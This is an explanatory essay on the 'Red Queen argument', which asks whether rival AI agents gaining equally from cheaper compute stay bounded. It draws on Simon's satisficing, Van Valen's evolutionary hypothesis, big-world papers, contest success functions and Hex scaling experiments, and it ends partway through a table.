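# The Red Queen argument about rival AI agents and cheaper compute

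## The question and the terms it needs

The Red Queen argument is a claim about what happens to competing AI systems as compute gets cheaper. Compute is the amount of computation a system can use, in training or while acting. Scarce compute is one reason an AI system does not find the best action available to it. It cannot examine every possible move, plan or design, so it examines some and takes one that is good enough. Many people expect this limit to loosen. If computation keeps getting cheaper, the same money buys a longer search every year, and the system's choices should come closer to those of an ideal maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

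Proponents of the Red Queen argument answer that the system has rivals, meaning other optimizers in the same environment whose success lowers its own. A trading program faces other trading programs, and a program that defends a network faces programs that attack it. These rivals buy compute at the same falling price, so a system could become far better at any task that doesn't change and still be no better placed against its current rivals. The related big world hypothesis attributes lasting limits to the size of the world relative to any agent in it, rather than to rivals.

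The two sides can agree that compute gets cheaper and that AI systems improve. They disagree about whether an improved agent still has to settle for solutions that are good enough. This matters for safety because many worries about AI concern systems that pursue a slightly wrong goal as hard as possible. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because the two sides measure different things and call them all capability.

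### Settling for good enough

The vocabulary of limits goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. Economists of his day assumed a chooser who attaches a definite payoff to every possible outcome, ranks all the outcomes consistently and computes which option is best. Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* objected that there was no evidence that people do, or can do, these computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory of choosers who have the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. Such a chooser is a bounded agent, meaning that its limited compute, memory or information keeps it from finding the best action. Simon counted these inner limits as part of the problem the agent has to solve. An animal's computing speed restricts its options much as its top running speed does.

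Simon's main simplification was to reduce the payoffs to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. If someone selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory. The obvious objection is that any sane seller prefers $25,000. The simplest of Simon's several replies is that offers may come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller then accepts the first offer of at least $15,000.

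In an appendix, Simon derived a rule for the seller's best acceptance price. On any given day, it equals the sale price he can expect if he keeps the house that day and sets all his later prices optimally. To use the rule, he needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without that information starts high, watches what people bid, and moves his price up or down until he gets an offer he accepts.

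This is satisficing, which means taking an option that meets a threshold of good enough instead of searching for the best one. The 1955 paper describes the idea but doesn't use the word, which Simon used in a sequel in 1956. The term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957, according to the introduction to Competition Policy International's reprint of the paper.

Simon called the threshold the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology, and he allowed it to change. The level rises when an agent finds satisfactory options easily, and when the agent has difficulty, it falls until some option meets it. An agent that has difficulty can also widen the set of options it considers. In Simon's terms, an agent is more persistent the more it relies on widening the set rather than lowering its aspiration level.

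Satisficing differs from maximizing with search costs included in what the agent knows. Simon wrote that if payoffs and search costs were measured in the same units, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But he thought that the agent in general does not know these costs, which was why he wanted less ambitious models. An agent that weighs known costs will search longer as soon as searching gets cheaper. For an agent of Simon's kind, cheaper compute acts through the aspiration level, and the effect could support either side of the dispute. Cheaper compute makes satisfactory options easier to find, so the level rises and the agent behaves more like a maximizer. If it also improves the rivals, satisfactory options become harder to find again, and the level may stay where it was. Simon called his rule about rising and falling levels vague, so it cannot settle which side is right.

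Simon's other main example, chess, has an opponent, whereas the buyers in his house-selling example do not plot against the seller. He suggested that a player in the middle game looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the other side replies, and accepts a good move where the theory requires the best one. In a rough trial on two positions, he needed to consider fewer than 100 continuations, although sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal ones. The seller can set a satisfactory price in advance and on his own, but whether a chess move is satisfactory depends on the opponent's possible replies, and such a move is harder to find against a strong opponent than against a weak one.

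In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) ranks the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. The Red Queen argument is about environments where other agents make up a large part of that structure and keep getting better.

### The Red Queen

The name comes from a scene in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Alice and the Red Queen run until Alice is out of breath, but they stay in the same spot. Alice says that in her country, running like that would generally get you somewhere. The Queen replies that Alice's must be a slow sort of country. In the Queen's country, it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place", and you have to run at least twice as fast to get anywhere else.

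Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, borrowed the scene in 1973 for a puzzle about fossils. Does a lineage's chance of dying out depend on how long it has already lasted? One would expect old lineages to be safer, since selection has had longer to improve them and has already removed the weak ones. Van Valen collected the lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. For each kind of organism, he plotted the logarithm of the number of groups that reached a given age against that age. Such a plot is a straight line if the risk of extinction is constant, and flattens out towards the right if the risk falls with age. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2010) recounts that he filled six and a half pages with these plots, and that the lines were mostly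 straight.

Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, gives the law as a formula:

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−λt)

Here N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number still alive after t million years, and λ is the rate of extinction per million years. Half the species are extinct after (ln 2)/λ million years, which is about 7 million years if we take an invented λ of 0.1. Half of the remaining species die out in the next 7 million years, and a species that has already lasted 50 million years is as likely to survive another million as one that has just appeared. The rate differs between kinds of organism. Early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones, and Mesozoic ammonites about twice as fast as early trilobites.

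If evolution improves species, why does it not make them safer? Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment is largely made up of other species, which are evolving too. When two or more populations adapt to each other's changes, the process is called co-evolution. In Solé's example, a prey animal becomes faster or harder to see, so its predator needs more speed or better sight. Each change has a drawback, and neither animal can change without limit. Biologists have since observed such evolutionary races in the laboratory, for instance between parasites and their hosts.

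Van Valen thought of the whole as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the others lose. In *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), he argued that the energy available to a set of interacting organisms is roughly constant, and that a species' success is the amount of that energy it controls. One species' gain therefore equals the net loss of all the species it interacts with. He saw the organisms as playing against each other, with the physical environment ordinarily setting only the conditions of the game. He also named exceptions, such as the first organisms to invade the land or settle a new lake, which are not dividing a fixed stock among themselves and older occupants.

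This is compatible with progress. A modern predator may be a better hunter than its distant ancestor by any fixed test, but it hunts modern prey, which may have become better at escaping.

The law about fossils has held up less well than the metaphor. Palaeontologists questioned it early on, and *Age-Dependent Extinction and the Neutral Theory of Biodiversity* (Saulsbury, Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) reports that an extinction risk that declines with age seems at least as common as a constant one. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (Zliobaite, 2017) tries to save the hypothesis by proposing that competition between species mainly governs when a group reaches its peak, while physical causes mainly govern when it dies out. The argument about compute borrows Van Valen's explanation, not his fossil curves. Evidence that extinction risk changes with age would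 make the name awkward, but it would not show that rival AI agents fail to keep pace with each other.

### Three yardsticks

The Red Queen argument, applied to AI, is that relative standing stays fixed while absolute capability grows, because rivals all benefit from cheaper compute. Absolute capability is performance against a fixed task or a fixed opponent. Relative standing is performance against rivals at the same date. People often confuse these two with a third quantity, exploitability, which is how much more a perfect opponent would gain against an agent's strategy than against optimal play. A perfect opponent knows the agent's strategy and chooses the best reply to it.

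Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to compute all three by hand. A win is worth 1 point, a loss costs 1 and a tie counts 0. Suppose two players both choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. They have the same strategy, so neither has an edge, and each averages 0 against the other. Now replace one of them with a perfect opponent. Its best reply is to play paper every round. It beats rock in half the rounds, ties in a quarter and loses to scissors in a quarter:

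½ · 1 + ¼ · 0 + ¼ · (−1) = 0.25

So it gains 0.25 points a round against either player. Optimal play is to choose each of the three moves at random with equal probability, and no opponent can gain anything against that on average. The exploitability of the rock-heavy strategy is therefore 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. The two players could play each other for years with an even score and not notice this weakness.

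Next, let both players change in the same way, and keep a frozen copy of the old rock-heavy player as the fixed opponent:

| Strategy of both players | Score against each other | Score against the frozen player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock ½, paper ¼, scissors ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always paper | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Each move ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both switch to paper, they now beat the frozen player, so by that test their absolute capability has gone up. But anyone who plays scissors now wins a full point from them every round, four times what a perfect opponent could win before. If both move to the optimal mixture instead, their exploitability drops to zero, but their score against the frozen player doesn't change. The rivals' relative score is 0 in every row. An even score between rivals can therefore occur while their play is improving, getting worse or cycling.

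The same ambiguity arises in self-play, in which an agent trains against itself or its earlier versions. The method needs no teacher, because the opponent gets stronger as the learner does. But in a symmetrical game, an agent's average score against its current copy stays even throughout training. Its developers have to measure progress another way, such as through matches against saved earlier versions.

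Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players, measure relative standing but are easy to mistake for an absolute measure. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 for the stronger player, and a gap of 200 means odds of about 3 to 1. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction the same, because predictions depend only on the gaps. A rise in rating can show a rise in absolute capability only if some opponent in the pool has not changed.

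## The argument and its premises

In full, the Red Queen argument has four premises:

1. Rivals are a large part of what makes an agent's environment hard.
2. The rivals' compute grows at the same rate as the agent's.
3. An agent's results against its rivals depend on the ratio of its compute to theirs, not on the amounts.
4. An agent's relative standing decides whether its limits bind, that is, whether a shortage of compute still makes it settle for good enough.

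The conclusion is that cheaper compute does not bring the agent closer to behaving like an unbounded maximizer.

Suppose one trading program has twice the compute of another. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and both owners keep spending the same amount, each program gets ten times as much compute and the ratio stays two to one. If only the ratio matters, the bigger program beats the smaller one as often as before. If other traders are most of what makes trading hard, each program's overall position hardly changes either. And if that position determines whether a program has to settle for good-enough decisions, a program that had to settle before still does.

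Any of the premises can fail. The argument barely applies to weather forecasting, because the atmosphere does not become harder to predict when forecasters buy faster computers. Growth rates differ if one firm gets chips that its competitors can't buy. The claim about ratios is false for noughts and crosses, where two programs that can both search the whole game will always draw, even if one has a thousand times the compute of the other. Economists have formulas for contests that specify exactly when equal growth leaves the odds unchanged. The premise about limits differs from the others because it turns a claim about competition into a claim about how agents choose.

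### The big world hypothesis

The clearest published source for this line of thought is a 2024 workshop paper by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. Both work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Javed had presented the hypothesis in a March 2023 talk, summarized in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). According to the hypothesis, for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and even with infinite data the agent would lack the capacity to represent the best policy, meaning the best rule for picking an action in every situation.

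Javed and Sutton also describe the opposite view, that agents have more capacity than their problems need. If so, an agent with enough training should find the right solution and keep it. Cheaper compute seems to support this view, since an agent that is too small today might be large enough in ten years.

They give two reasons why the world does not shrink relative to the agent as compute grows. First, agents with more compute also get better sensors, so they have more data to process. For example, a camera with twice the resolution in each direction and twice the frame rate produces eight times as many numbers per second. Second, the world contains other agents, which grow more complex as compute gets cheaper.

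Finer sensing is weak support for the Red Queen argument. An agent can ignore the extra pixels, so a better camera need not make it worse at anything it could do before. The camera only raises what an ideal agent could achieve with it. The point about other agents is much closer to the argument and roughly amounts to its first two premises. But it is also broader, because partners and bystanders make the world more complex just as rivals do. And even if the world stays too big for an agent to master, the agent's odds could still change.

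In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so they have both a commercial and a scientific stake in the hypothesis.

Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts the hypothesis with Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that deep networks will keep converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. Both could be true, since networks could converge and still all be far too small to model the world fully. If they do converge, though, an agent could infer a good deal about its rivals' beliefs from its own model of the world, and rivals would add less to the difficulty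 than their size suggests.

### Formal versions of a big world

Two papers turn the hypothesis into mathematics. In the earlier one, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, wrote the limit directly into the agent. Their agent watches a stream of observations and forecasts the next one. It can't keep the whole history, only a memory state, and the information this state holds about the history may not exceed an amount c, the agent's capacity. The agent's error is the average gap between its forecast and the best forecast anyone could make from the full history. Kumar and colleagues call a world k-complex if the lowest achievable error L falls as a power of capacity:

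L(c) = Θ(1/cᵏ)

The symbol Θ means that the two sides are within constant factors of each other. If k is 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to about a tenth, and the next tenfold increase does the same. If k is ½, the same cut takes a hundred times the capacity. In many classical statistical problems, by contrast, the error falls exponentially, so an agent soon has about as much capacity as it can use.

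The example is Rule 110, a row of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. On an infinite row, this rule can carry out any computation. The experiment used a row of 32 cells, and a neural network that saw only 16 of them had to predict up to 16 steps ahead. The hidden cells can influence the visible ones only across the border between them, so they matter more the further ahead the network predicts. At the longer horizons, doubling the network's capacity roughly halved its error.

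This world has no rivals, and the agent only predicts. In theory, no finite agent ever masters this world, but if k is 1, three tenfold increases in capacity would cut the error to about a thousandth of the original. An agent can therefore remain bounded forever and still come steadily closer to ideal performance, contrary to the Red Queen argument. The argument's conclusion follows only if the world becomes harder as the agent grows.

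Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) later objected, in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, that explicit caps can be ad hoc, hard to measure and an obstacle to scaling up. To get a limit that nobody has to impose by hand, they put the agent inside its environment. One suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that all follow the same simple local rule. Patterns on this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite region could in principle run an agent, with some cells holding its memory and others carrying observations in and actions out. Because the region is finite, the agent has a finite number of internal states and cannot produce some behaviours.

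What should such an agent aim for? Lewandowski and colleagues propose interactivity, which measures how far an agent's past helps to predict a complicated future:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's future observations and actions over some period. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest such program when it is given the agent's past as input. An agent that outputs only zeros scores close to nothing, because its future is simple. An agent that outputs coin flips also scores close to nothing, because its past does not help to predict them. But suppose an agent repeatedly recites a random block of a million bits from memory. A program without the past has to contain all million bits, while a program with the past needs little more than an instruction to copy them, so the agent scores about a million. The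 agent has to store those million bits to recite them, so scoring this high requires enough capacity to hold them.

The main theorem places the highest interactivity an agent can reach between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, apart from constants. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates its own record. But the record includes observations, which can come from outside the agent, so this step is safest for an agent that sees only its own outputs.

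According to a second theorem, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This is partly a result of how Lewandowski and colleagues define the score. No program can compute interactivity exactly in general, so they replace it with the prediction errors of a frozen predictor minus those of one that keeps learning. If the agent's predictor stops learning, the two predictors make the same errors and the score is zero.

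Neither proof involves rival agents. The grid can contain other agents, but the bounds depend only on the agent's own capacity, and a tenfold increase in that capacity raises both bounds about tenfold. Because the environment is infinite, every finite agent is equally negligible beside it, whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre. The theorems therefore support the claim that an agent always has limits, but they give no reason to think that it gains nothing by growing.

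The experiments are further still from competition, because they have no external environment. The agent's only input is its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. One network chooses the actions and a linear predictor forecasts them. The network scores well if a frozen copy of the predictor forecasts badly while a copy that keeps learning forecasts well. The scores of deep networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, collapsed. Deep networks with only linear layers sustained their scores, and improved a lot with more layers and slightly with wider ones. The deepest had four layers. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that instability in their training method may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of network. The frozen predictor is the nearest thing to an opponent. A fresh copy replaces it at every step, but no copy learns while it is forecasting.

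### Simulating an equal

As Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent that is part of its environment must be smaller than the environment. It cannot hold a complete model of the environment, because that model would have to include a complete model of the agent itself. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." An agent has almost the same difficulty modeling a rival of its own size.

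Suppose the agent and its rival each have a billion bits of memory and can perform a billion operations per move. If the rival's internal state can't be compressed, an exact copy of it fills the agent's entire memory, leaving no room for the program that runs the copy or the one that picks an action. If the rival uses all its operations on a move, simulating that move takes all of the agent's operations too, and comparing 30 possible actions by the rival's reply to each would take 30 billion. Lewandowski and colleagues use similar accounting in their proof about learning, where an agent can use only a fraction of its capacity for prediction because it also has to select actions and update its memory.

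The problem gets worse if the rival is also trying to copy the agent. An exact copy of the rival then contains a copy of the agent, which contains a copy of the rival, and so on without end.

Giving both sides a thousand times more memory and speed changes none of this, as long as the rival uses the extra capacity. The premise about ratios is right on this one point, because whether a rival fits inside the agent depends on their relative sizes.

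But an agent rarely needs a full simulation. An opponent of the rock-heavy player in rock-paper-scissors can use only the probabilities of that player's three moves, even if the player runs on a supercomputer. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* mentions that a large environment may contain other copies of the agent. Such a copy can be the easiest rival to predict, because it will do whatever the agent does if it receives the same inputs and uses no randomness. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability doesn't need to predict anyone. Many chess programs replace a model of the opponent with the crude assumption that it will make the best reply they can find.

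The rival can't fully simulate the agent either. The opponents an agent actually meets may therefore fail to exploit weaknesses that a perfect opponent would exploit. The impossibility of full simulation doesn't settle how well players with limited computing power can outguess each other, which is a question for theorems about such players.

### When limits bind

The weakest premise is that an agent's relative standing decides whether its limits constrain it. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. If two players who favor rock both switch to choosing each move with equal probability, they still break even against each other, so their relative standing hasn't changed. But their limits no longer matter, because nobody can exploit them and even an unbounded maximizer could not do better against such an opponent.

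The premise is more plausible in games too large for anyone to play near-optimally, provided that what counts as good enough rises with the strength of the rivals. This standard, which Simon calls the aspiration level, could rise in this way where competitors divide a fixed total, as Van Valen's species divide a fixed supply of energy. For example, a trader who needs 5 per cent of a market's profits has to search harder once the other traders do.

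Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* uses a different test of whether limits matter. It calls a learning problem a small world if the number of possible states is much smaller than the learner's memory, and a big world otherwise. In small worlds, the best way to learn with limited memory is almost Bayesian, meaning it comes close to weighing all the evidence by the rules of probability. In big worlds, the best way is quite different, and even persistent overconfidence or ignoring correlations can be optimal. The test compares the learner's memory with the problem, not with anyone else's memory, so enough extra memory turns a fixed problem from a big world into a small one. But if the problem is to work out the full internal state of an equally large rival, the number of possible states grows along with the memory, and the world stays big. The premise can therefore hold for some of an agent's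 problems and fail for others.

An agent may also use less compute when no rival is improving. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, tested this on 46 Atari games. A standard learning agent, DQN, picks an action 12 times a second. Their version could hold an action for up to eight times as long and was penalized for each new decision. It averaged 3.6 decisions a second and outscored DQN on 75 per cent of the games after the same number of training decisions. Changing the penalty changed how much compute the agents used.

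The agents also adjusted their pace to each game and to the situation within it. But the games do not get harder as compute gets cheaper, so no improving rival set the limit. This is evidence against the premise as a general rule. It is weaker evidence about satisficing, because the agents that decided less often mostly scored higher, and deciding less often may not have made their moves worse.

### A strong and a weak conclusion

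People who accept the argument may mean different things by its conclusion. The strong version is that an agent's relative standing stays exactly constant as compute gets cheaper, while the weak version is that rivals offset part of the agent's gain. Over a long period, the difference between the two becomes very large.

Suppose that each doubling of an agent's compute would add 100 Elo points to its lead over a rival that stood still, and that the two start level. The figure of 100 is invented, but the Elo formula then gives the agent's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

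| Share of the gain that the rival takes back | Score after one doubling | Score after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 99.7% |
| Half | 57% | 95% |
| Nine-tenths | 51% | 64% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

If a rival cancels nine-tenths of each gain, the agent's relative position barely changes after one doubling. After ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, the agent has the lead that one unopposed doubling would have given it. The strong version therefore requires the premises about growth rates and ratios to hold exactly, or their errors to cancel. The weak version requires only that the rival get some benefit from the trend.

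Players cannot all be in the upper rows of the table, because if one scores 64 per cent, the other scores 36. Their average is 50 per cent however much compute they have, so the average player's relative standing in a zero-sum game is constant by arithmetic. This would be true whether both players became perfect or both chose their moves without any computation.

All competitors can gain at once only in the parts of their environment that do not adapt to counter them. A trading program that estimates wheat harvests from satellite images can improve every year, because the wheat does not change in response to its estimates. Its profit from the estimates may still shrink as other programs learn to make them. In this mixed case, the weak conclusion is true, but the program still moves closer to ideal choices in part of its work. To show that it moves no closer at all, a defender of the argument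 needs both the strong conclusion and the premise that standing decides whether limits bind, and that premise already fails in rock-paper-scissors.

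## When equal growth in compute leaves the odds unchanged

The premise that only the ratio of compute matters is the easiest to test, because economists have a formula, called a contest success function, that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. They use these functions to study lobbying, lawsuits, advertising, patent races and wars, where the effort is mostly money or labour. For competing AI systems, the effort can be compute.

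### Ratios and differences

The economist Gordon Tullock studied what people spend to win favours from governments, and most of the literature uses his formula. If two players put in efforts A and B, the first wins with probability

p = A^r / (A^r + B^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly the result depends on effort. If r is 1, the contest works like a raffle, and a player who buys two of the three tickets wins two times in three. If r is close to 0, the contest is nearly a coin toss, and if r is very large, the player who puts in more effort almost always wins.

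Now multiply both efforts by the same factor g:

(gA)^r / ((gA)^r + (gB)^r) = g^r · A^r / (g^r · (A^r + B^r)) = A^r / (A^r + B^r)

The factor g cancels whatever the values of g and r. The Red Queen argument depends on this property, which is called scale invariance.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that this formula is only one of two natural families. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed that success may depend on the difference between the efforts instead:

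p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − B)))

Here k measures how much each unit of difference in compute affects the odds. Suppose k is 0.7, one player has 2 units of compute and the other has 1. The table compares the chances that the player with more compute wins this contest and a ratio contest in which r is 1.

| Compute of the two players | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 67% |
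| 3 and 2 (one more unit each) | 60% | 67% |
| 4 and 2 (both doubled) | 67% | 80% |
| 20 and 10 (both times ten) | 67% | 99.9% |

The two formulas give the same result at the start. But under the difference form, equal percentage growth increasingly favors whoever was already ahead, so cheaper compute would badly hurt the smaller player's chances. If compute worked this way, the Red Queen argument would be wrong about every contest between unequal rivals.

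Hirshleifer had two objections to the ratio form. First, it implies that a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any, yet a country that surrenders usually keeps something, because it is hard for the victor to find and carry off all the spoils. Second, he argued that in war the biggest gain comes when a force grows from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, which fits the difference form but not the ratio form. He expected ratios to matter under nearly ideal conditions, such as a uniform battlefield and full information, and differences to matter where the losing side has refuges or the winner gets tired or distracted.

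The first complaint applies to game-playing programs too. A program with almost no compute can still make random legal moves and will occasionally win, so the ratio form cannot be right all the way down to zero compute.

### What the axioms assume

Skaperdas (1996) derived both formulas from axioms in *Contest success functions*. The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that third parties' efforts don't affect how two contestants fare against each other. In the resulting additive form, a function f converts each player's effort into a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. Between two players, the odds are f(A) to f(B).

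A further axiom then determines f. If multiplying both efforts by the same factor g must leave the odds unchanged, f(gA)/f(gB) has to equal f(A)/f(B) for every g. The only increasing functions that satisfy this are powers such as A^r. If instead adding the same amount D to both efforts must leave the odds unchanged, f has to be an exponential, which gives the difference form. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls these requirements scale invariance and translation invariance, and characterizes a family of contests that satisfy a mixture of the two.

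We can't use the axioms to determine whether the Red Queen argument is right about compute, because scale invariance is one of the assumptions from which the ratio form is derived. The axioms do show how strong the premise is, since equal growth must leave the odds unchanged for every growth factor and every pair of starting amounts.

*Contest Functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, covers a variation that gives one contestant a fixed advantage by multiplying its strength by a constant. For example, a better algorithm might make each unit of one firm's compute count as three. Equal growth still cancels out, because the factor of three is the same before and after. The premise therefore holds even if rivals differ in efficiency, as long as their relative efficiency stays the same as they grow.

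The other variation allows for contests that nobody wins:

p = f(A) / (s + f(A) + f(B))

Jia and colleagues suggest thinking of the constant s as a third contestant, Nature, whose effort never changes. In a patent race, for example, Nature wins if neither firm makes the discovery. Suppose f(A) = A and s = 3. If the bigger firm has 2 units of compute and the smaller one has 1, the bigger firm succeeds 33 per cent of the time, the smaller one succeeds 17 per cent of the time, and both fail half the time. If both get ten times as much compute, these figures become 61, 30 and 9 per cent. The bigger firm is still twice as likely to win as the smaller one, but both now succeed almost twice as often, because Nature's effort hasn't grown.

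### Elo ratings as a contest function

To find out which formula describes compute, one needs measurements of how winning depends on it. Researchers usually report these as Elo ratings, and the conversion is short. A player whose rating is R_A beats one whose rating is R_B with odds of

10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

Suppose that a player's rating rises by s points whenever its compute grows tenfold, so that R = s · log₁₀(compute) plus a constant. The constant drops out of the difference between two players' ratings, which leaves s · log₁₀(A/B), and the odds become

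10^(s · log₁₀(A/B)/400) = (A/B)^(s/400)

This is the ratio form with r = s/400. A slope of 400 points per tenfold increase means an exponent of 1, and a slope of 200 means an exponent of ½. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, derive this relationship and note that it can hide a power law, because ratings plotted against the logarithm of compute form a straight line while the underlying playing strength grows as a power of compute.

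The Elo formula is a difference form, because only the gap between ratings matters. The odds can still depend on the ratio of the players' compute, because a rating is a logarithm, and a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Equal growth in compute leaves the odds unchanged if a player's rating rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, but it favours the leader if the rating rises by the same amount with each additional unit. Which of these holds is an empirical question.

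*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also points out that, under this conversion, playing strength may grow without limit but a win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Suppose two players with an exponent of 1 start out equal, and only one of them gains compute. That player wins 91 per cent of games with ten times as much compute as its opponent, and 99.9 per cent with a thousand times as much. Its strength has then grown a thousandfold, but most of that growth barely shows in its results against the unchanged player.

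### The Hex experiment

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports the founding experiment on compute and head-to-head strength. The experiment used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules, and a researcher can make it harder just by enlarging the board. The players were small versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games only by playing against itself. Its neural network generates candidate moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network then trains on the games played with the improved moves.

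Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide. The networks ranged from a single layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, then had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pair and each side starting half of them, for a total of about 700 million games. The whole study used little compute by the standards of the field, roughly 500 hours of training on a consumer graphics card.

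Ratings from such a tournament are only relative, so Jones anchored them using MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on Hex boards up to 9 cells wide. Perfect play was set to a rating of zero, and anything weaker got a negative rating. The best AlphaZero agents won as often as they lost against MoHex.

Jones took the highest rating that any agent reached for each board size and amount of training compute. On each board size, as compute grows, the best rating stays flat at the level of random play, then climbs, then flattens again at perfect play. During the climb, a tenfold increase in compute raises the best rating by about 500 Elo points. Jones's rule of thumb for this relationship is that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time.

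Ratings also rose smoothly with compute, without sudden jumps. Before running the experiment, Jones thought ratings might jump at some amount of compute, where an agent discovers a key insight. A jump would break scale invariance. As two rivals grew together, the larger would reach the insight first, and its odds of winning would rise sharply, then fall back when the smaller one reached it too. Jones cautioned that the lack of jumps could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

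Ratings like these are unreliable in games where strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. To check, Jones rated the agents again using only games against a single top player. The results were noisier but had the same shape, with a slope of 600 points instead of 510. By the conversion above, this changes the exponent from about 1.3 to 1.5, so the exponent is known only roughly, but scale invariance doesn't depend on its exact value.

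### Drawing random numbers

To explain why a player with twice the compute should win two-thirds of the time, Jones offered a toy model from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Each player draws one random number for each unit of compute it has, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 200/300, or two-thirds. The probability is the same if they draw 2,000 and 1,000.

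The model is exactly Tullock's raffle with an exponent of 1. Jia and colleagues describe earlier work by Baye and Hoppe on innovation tournaments, in which firms run many parallel experiments and the firm with the most valuable design gets the patent. That contest also reduces to the ratio form with an exponent of 1. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same result as a benchmark for language-model agents. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, so an agent whose rating rises more slowly uses its extra compute less efficiently than independent attempts would.

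Perhaps a Hex agent has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, and the agent with the better strategy wins. Jones raised this idea but, on the evidence available, called the match between the toy model and the measured results serendipity. The match is also only approximate. In the toy model, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of games. With the fitted slope of 510, it wins 71 per cent, and 1.7 times the compute is enough to win two-thirds. Neumann and Gros point out that the measured exponent is about 1.3, while the toy model requires 1.

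The toy model also depends on there always being a higher number to find. If the players roll an ordinary die instead of drawing random numbers, and ties are split evenly, the first player wins 66 per cent of the time with two rolls against one. With 20 rolls against 10, the figure falls to 57 per cent because both players have usually rolled a six. With 200 against 100, it is 50 per cent, since both have almost certainly found the best possible result and searching twice as much gives no advantage.

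### Where the curve flattens

Hex has such a best possible result, and Jones's fitted curve shows what happens as two players approach it. On the 9-wide board the rising part of the fit is

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(compute) − 430 · 9 − 4,400

where compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The rating cannot exceed 0, which is perfect play, and the fit puts random play at about −1,860. The table follows two players, one of which always has twice the compute of the other.

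| Training compute of the two players | Ratings | Bigger player wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² and 2 × 10¹² | −1,860 and −1,860 | 50% |
| 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁴ | −1,130 and −976 | 71% |
| 10¹⁵ and 2 × 10¹⁵ | −620 and −466 | 71% |
| 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁶ | −110 and 0 | 65% |
| 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0 and 0 | 50% |

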